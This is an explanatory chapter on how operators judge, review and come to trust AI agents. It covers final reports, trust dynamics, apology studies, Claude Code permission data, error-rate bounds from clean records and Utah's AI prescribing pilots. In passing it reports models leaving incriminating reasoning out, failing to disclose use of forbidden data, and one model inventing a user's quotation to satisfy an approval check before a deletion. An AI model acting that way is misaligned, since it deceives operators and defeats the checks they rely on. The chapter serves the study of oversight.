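The trend towards openness is mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Operators seldom see much of an agent's reasoning anyway. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and a typical passage was 40 characters long.

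When asked directly, models often disclose things they left out of their reports. Anthropic gave models problems whose answers they could come across in data they weren't supposed to use. Even when instructed to report seeing such data, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes where it had seen it. When the instructions described using the data as cheating, all the models became less likely to mention it, but in the vast majority of cases they admitted it when asked in a follow-up message. So it makes sense for an operator to ask "Which of these did you not check?" before relying on a report. The answer still comes from the model, so it is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out.

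A reason the agent gives can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it isn't what drove the model's choice. If the agent writes that a travel package's flight lands before the opening session, the operator can check this against the timetable, and it is a good reason to buy the package. Faithfulness matters more when the operator wants to predict what the agent will do next. If the agent says it chose a hotel because it was near the venue, but a planted sentence determined the choice, the operator shouldn't expect the next hotel to be near the venue.

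### What a final report should contain

A good report covers what the agent did, what it didn't do, what it assumed, and what the operator can still undo. It also gives evidence for each claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking any claim that no action verified. "All tests pass" would then link to a test run or carry a warning. Hossain and colleagues similarly want approval requests to show gaps in evidence.

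As with approval requests, the evidence should come from records that the agent can't write to. Anthropic describes an internal session in which a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Claude Fable 5.1 satisfied it by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, but a reader can't tell an invented quotation from a real one unless real quotations link to the original message.

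Anthropic also gives an example of a report that handles an unrequested change well. A user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to add a median to a script that calculated people's average age. The script counted missing ages as zero, so the model corrected the average as well. In its report, the model acknowledged that this went slightly beyond the request, explained why, and gave the line of code that would reverse the change. Given the same task, Mythos 5 left the zeros in place, warned that they lowered both figures, and offered to change them. Mythos 5 kept closer to the request, but either report contains enough information for the user to decide what to do about the zeros.

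The following report on the Lisbon trip uses invented details.

| Part | What the operator reads | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Done | Bought flights and three hotel nights for £846, in one payment | Travel site's confirmation; card record |
| Done | Told the organisers you arrive on Tuesday 9 March at 17:20; left out the hotel, as you asked | Copy of the sent email |
| Not done | No transfer booked from the airport | None needed |
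| Not checked | Whether the fare includes a cabin bag | The confirmation doesn't mention bags |
| Assumed | The general enquiries address is the right one for travel details | Conference contact page |
| Can still undo | Nothing: the package is non-refundable and the email has gone, but a correction is possible | Fare terms; mail service |

If the assumption about the address is wrong, the operator can still forward the email to someone else. If the agent had assumed that a hotel an hour from the venue was acceptable, it should have said so in the confirmation request, because the operator can do little about it after the payment.

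The agent's report omits the several dozen pages it loaded, since none of them cost anything or left anything to undo. They belong in a log that the operator can open if the hotel turns out to be a bad choice. The unanswered question about the cabin bag should appear near the top of the report, because only that item might cost the operator another £60.

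## How operators come to trust an agent, and lose that trust

When the Lisbon trip goes well and the report is accurate, the operator has a reason to check the next trip less closely. After ten good trips they may skim the agent's requests, and after fifty they may let it pay without approval. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, but the operator knows only about the mistakes they have noticed.

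### Trust, reliance and calibration

People use "trust" both for an attitude towards a machine and for the act of depending on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates the two, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the agent pay without looking at the booking. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability. An operator who doubts an agent may still click "always allow" because a deadline is an hour away. Another may trust the agent but book the trip by hand because explaining the task would take longer.

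Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust can lead people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust can also do harm. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of having them.

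Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be too coarse. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. An operator who checks a 70% reliable agent and a 99% reliable one equally closely has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how much trust varies between the things a machine does, such as searching for fares and drafting emails.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) did both in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. Participants filled in a 12-item scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and the researchers recorded how often participants agreed with an AI system's answers. Agreement was evidence of reliance only when participants didn't know the answer themselves, because someone who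 can already see that a picture shows a cat may agree without relying on the system.

To measure calibration, researchers also have to know how often the agent is right. Comparing that rate with the operator's acceptance rate isn't enough, because the two can match even when the operator accepts proposals at random. If an agent is right 90% of the time and an operator accepts a random 90% of its proposals, the operator will accept about 90% of the wrong ones and reject about 10% of the right ones.

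### How one failure outweighs several successes

Most studies measure trust once, at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead model how it changes after each task. They represent a person's trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is its mean:

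trust = α / (α + β)

A success increases α by a weight wˢ, and a failure increases β by a weight wᶠ. Guo and Yang found that wᶠ was larger for most people, and one of their illustrations uses 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. The table applies those weights to an operator whose trust starts at 0.60, with invented starting values for α and β.

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
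| Before the first trip | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After five good bookings | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| After one booking for the wrong week | 160 | 90 | 0.64 |
| After five more good bookings | 260 | 90 | 0.74 |
| After another five | 360 | 90 | 0.80 |

One failure removes most of what five successes built, and the operator needs ten more successes to regain the same level of trust. If t is the trust just before a failure, the number of successes needed to restore it is:

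k = (wᶠ / wˢ) × t / (1 − t)

At a trust of 0.80 the second factor is 4, so even someone who weighed successes and failures equally would need four successes to make up for one failure. Because failures weigh 2.5 times as much, it takes ten. Recovery takes longer when trust is higher, and at 0.95 it takes 48 successes.

With more experience, each new event matters less. If the same operator sees 90 successes and 10 failures, α rises to 1,860 and β to 540, for a trust of about 0.78. Another failure then lowers it by less than two points, compared with 16 points after the fifth booking. Over time, trust settles at a level that depends on the agent's reliability r:

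r·wˢ / [r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ]

For an agent that is right 90% of the time, this gives a trust score of 0.78. The lower figure doesn't show that the operator trusts the agent too little, because a trust score isn't a probability and the harm from a bad booking may outweigh the benefit of a good one.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones. The drones searched for threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each participant, the model learned from the other 38 participants, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The model did badly with some participants, whose trust swung up and down. Four others almost always reported very low trust, whatever the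 drones did.

The model assumes that people learn at once whether each task succeeded. But an operator who never notices an unnecessary £60 baggage fee will count that booking as a success. If the agent fails 10% of the time but the operator notices only one failure in five, they see a failure rate of 2%, and the formula gives an eventual trust of 0.95 instead of 0.78.

Operators can also judge an agent by generalising from the tasks they can check. Pareek and colleagues alternated familiar shapes or animals, such as a rectangle or a horse, with ones that participants were unlikely to know. When the AI system had just named a familiar item correctly, the odds that people would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. That is reasonable if the system is equally good at both. But an operator who knows Lisbon's hotels well and has never read a fare's refund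 terms could easily trust an agent's account of them because it chose a good hotel.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

After a mistake, an agent can say something to try to win back the operator's trust. Researchers call this *trust repair*, and its most familiar form is an apology. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists the parts an apology can have, including regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right and a promise not to repeat the mistake. Experimenters often test some of these parts separately.

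Pareek and colleagues tested four such messages in an experiment with 300 people. The AI system named eight of ten items correctly in the first and third phases, but only two of ten in the second. Average trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale between the first two phases. Before the third phase, the system apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its underlying model had been updated, depending on the group. A fifth group saw no message. The table gives each message's estimated effect on final trust, in points on the same scale. The first row comes directly from the paper, and the others follow by subtraction from its published comparisons.

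| Message | Effect with shapes | Effect with animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update message had an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations of the earlier ratings, and an apology had an effect of about 0.3 or less. Apologising clearly worked better than denying responsibility, but Pareek and colleagues don't report a significance test comparing an apology with saying nothing.

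People who read about the update ended up trusting the system more than they had before it went wrong. The update was fictional, and the system was exactly as accurate in this group as in the other four. The announcement may have persuaded people because it gave them a reason to think the cause of the errors was gone. A company's claim to have fixed its agent could have the same effect whether or not it is true.

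Across the wider literature, attempts to repair trust have small effects. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 experiments on trust in robots, with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to matter in practice (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). In their earlier experiment, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. By the end, no apology, denial, explanation or promise had fully restored their trust (World Economic Forum, 2023).

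The evidence on promises is mixed. University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which promises did more than apologies or denials for people's belief in a robot's integrity and goodwill, though that is different from believing it will get the next task right. Similarly, in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology made people feel better about working with it but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

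Participants in these experiments had little to lose, and most dealt with a robot or a simulated classifier for less than an hour. Trust may be harder to restore in someone who has just lost £846. But restoring it isn't always desirable, since an apology doesn't make the next booking more accurate. An explanation can be more useful if the operator can check it. Suppose the agent reports that it read 09/03 as 3 September, and that it will now show each date beside the one on the conference page. The operator can judge the agent by whether the next request includes the second date.

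### How Claude Code users change with experience

Outside the laboratory, companies can see what users allow an agent to do but not how much they trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could set it to approve everything automatically.

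People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, which ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention.

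The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence that people supervise Claude well. Someone who approves every action can redirect Claude by rejecting one, but someone who uses automatic approval has to interrupt, so some increase would occur even if people were correcting Claude less often overall. Anthropic also reports the increases in automatic approval and interruptions separately, so the people who interrupt more may not be the ones who approve everything. And people may interrupt to add a new idea rather than to correct a mistake.

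Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did so more often as tasks became more complex, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. According to the study's summary, on the most complex tasks Claude asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The main text instead uses "more than twice as often" to compare Claude's questions on the most complex tasks with those on the simplest, though both claims may be true. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

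Convenience could explain much of the rise in automatic approval. People who tolerate approval prompts in their first session are tired of them by the hundredth, whether or not the agent has proved reliable. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

The mix of users in the data also changes as experience increases. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least five a day. People who disliked the product, or had been badly disappointed by it, would mostly have left long before that. If heavy users had preferred automatic approval from the start, its use would appear to rise with experience even if no individual ever changed their habits.

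Heavy users may also get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices. Sessions with novices ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. If heavy users tend to know their subject better, they could reasonably give the agent more latitude, because it succeeds more often under their direction. However, a model assigned the ratings from the transcripts, based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. It could have rated some users as novices because they failed to notice Claude's mistakes.

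The work also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. People may check a draft document less often than a repair to a live system simply because less can go wrong.

All three explanations probably contribute, and the published averages can't separate them. Following the same people over time would remove the effect of users leaving. Planting errors in sessions with automatic approval would show whether people who interrupt more also catch more of the errors.

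### Permissions that grow without trust

Figures from mid-2026 suggest that convenience is more important. Nearly half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Anthropic reports that the share with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The rule covered every command for 5% of users and a whole programming language for another 43%.

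Someone who writes a rule allowing Python probably wants to stop the prompts about Python and may not realise how much else the rule allows. The rule then gives the agent far more freedom than they have reason to trust it with. It also stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, and people who lose confidence in the agent may not think to do so. The number of users with a broad rule could therefore keep rising even if trust in the agent went up and down.

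Engineers at the software company Gusto were giving the agent more freedom because they found permission prompts annoying. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because this fatigue was pushing them towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Since August, when auto mode became the default on several plans, new users have also given Claude Code considerable freedom before they have any experience with it.

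Companies should be careful about treating permissive settings as a measure of trust. Choosing such settings is what Lee and See call reliance, and a person can rely on an agent out of impatience rather than trust.

### What a clean record proves

An operator might reasonably want to give an agent more freedom in return for good work. Suppose the agent has made 100 bookings and the operator has found nothing wrong with any of them. If its true error rate is e and the bookings are independent, the chance of 100 bookings without an error is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. Even an agent that gets 1% of its bookings wrong therefore has a 37% chance of making 100 without an error.

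To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. For n cases:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean bookings, the upper bound is 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean bookings.

This assumes that the operator would have noticed every error. If they catch only a share d of errors, they see errors at a rate of d × e, and the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(nd). The last column below sets d to 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught.

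| Cases with no error found | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

An agent that gets more than one in five bookings wrong can still appear to have made 100 perfect bookings if the reviewer is poor at catching errors. An operator who approves every request without checking it has almost no evidence of how reliable the agent is, no matter how many requests they approve.

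The cases also have to be independent of each other and similar to future ones. An agent that confuses the day and the month will misread 09/03 but not 19/03, because there is no nineteenth month. If its first hundred trips all began after the 12th, none of them could have revealed this fault, and a trip on 9 March could be its first failure.

How long a record should be before the operator stops reviewing depends on the stakes. By the formula for the value of a confirmation, review is worth its cost c when d × e × L is greater than c, where L is the loss from a mistake. A clean record puts an upper bound of 3/n on d × e, the rate at which the reviewer finds errors. The operator can therefore stop once 3L/n falls below c, or:

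n > 3L / c

If each review takes £2 worth of the operator's attention and a mistake costs £50, 75 clean cases are enough. If a mistake costs £1,000, the operator needs 1,500.

The catch rate cancels out of this formula because a careless reviewer's record provides less evidence about the agent, but giving up a careless review also loses less protection. This doesn't make the agent safe. After 1,500 cases reviewed at a catch rate of 13.6%, the error rate could still be about 1.5%, which would mean an expected loss of £15 per action. The operator would be right to stop these reviews, but would need a better safeguard in their place, such as refundable fares.

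If a reviewer catches every error, finding one in 100 cases rather than none raises the upper bound on the agent's error rate from 3% to about 4.7%, which is less than people might expect. In Guo and Yang's model, by contrast, one early failure lowered the operator's trust by 16 points. That stronger reaction may still be justified if the mistake exposes a fault that is likely to recur, such as misreading dates.

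### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot program in Utah reduces physician review of an AI system as it treats more patients. On 5 October 2026 the state approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

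If a physician who never misses an error finds none in the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, up to 12 of the next 400 patients, whose prescriptions go out before anyone reviews them, would get a wrong one. After 500 clean cases, the bound falls to 0.6%. If the physician caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, the two bounds would be 22% and 4.4%. A physician judging a familiar condition should do much better than a tester clicking through shell commands, but these physicians' catch rate is unknown. Planting a few wrong prescriptions would be a good way to measure it.

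Averages over all patients can also hide a risk to a few of them. For example, pregnancy rules out some acne treatments. If one patient in fifty is pregnant, only about ten in a sample of 500 would test whether the system handles this correctly. Even if it made no errors in those ten cases, the upper bound on its error rate for pregnant patients would be about 26%.

These uncertainties are easier to accept because the system is limited in what it may prescribe. A patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates their skin, so reviewing a decision a few days later still does some good. That delay would be much harder to defend for drugs that can do lasting harm after one dose.

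Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, counts renewals separately for each class of drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in a class before the system can renew that class by itself. About 10% of renewals then go to a random safety review. A good record with blood pressure drugs therefore doesn't allow the system to renew antidepressants by itself. If all 250 renewals in a class were correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%.

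Random sampling saves work, but it finds new faults late. Suppose a fault starts to affect one renewal in 100. If reviewers check a random 10% of renewals, the system will on average have issued ten faulty ones by the time a reviewer sees one, and more if the reviewer misses it.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

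### When the count should start again

An agent's track record applies only to the model that produced it, so an agent that gets a new model under the same name starts without one. Newer models are usually better, but not in every respect. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things its users would strongly object to. People may trust updates too readily, since participants in an experiment by Pareek and colleagues trusted a system more when they heard about an update. An update may reduce mistakes, but operators have reason to check whether it did.

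Starting from nothing after every update would be impractical when companies release new models every few months. The Beta model allows a compromise. The operator who had seen 90 successes and 10 failures had an α of 1,860 and a β of 540. Dividing both by ten leaves trust at 0.78 but makes it respond much faster to new outcomes. One failure would lower it by 13 points instead of less than two. In practice, an operator could keep the agent's existing permissions for harmless work and closely review its consequential actions for the first few weeks.

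A new kind of task calls for a fuller reset, as in Utah's rule for each class of drugs. A hundred good fare searches are poor evidence of how the agent will word a complaint to an airline. Higher stakes matter even when the task stays the same. An agent that has bought 75 train tickets at £50 each has, by the formula above, earned the right to buy the next one alone, but not to spend £1,000 on a package. New tools or wider access should also count as a change, because they let the agent make mistakes it couldn't make before.

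An agent should also lose some of its freedom when it makes errors. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* found that people became less willing to give a robot further work after as few as two errors, and proposed that repeated errors should automatically make the robot ask for human confirmation again. An automatic rule helps because the operator may be too annoyed to judge the agent fairly or too busy to change a setting. The rule works only for errors that somebody detects, so the count should include those the operator discovers later, such as a baggage fee on the card statement.

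Unlike an "always allow" rule, a permission with an expiry date would prompt the operator to check for changes that had gone unnoticed. If the operator's approval for purchases under £50 ran out after three months, the agent would have to ask again, and the operator could look at what it had bought since then.
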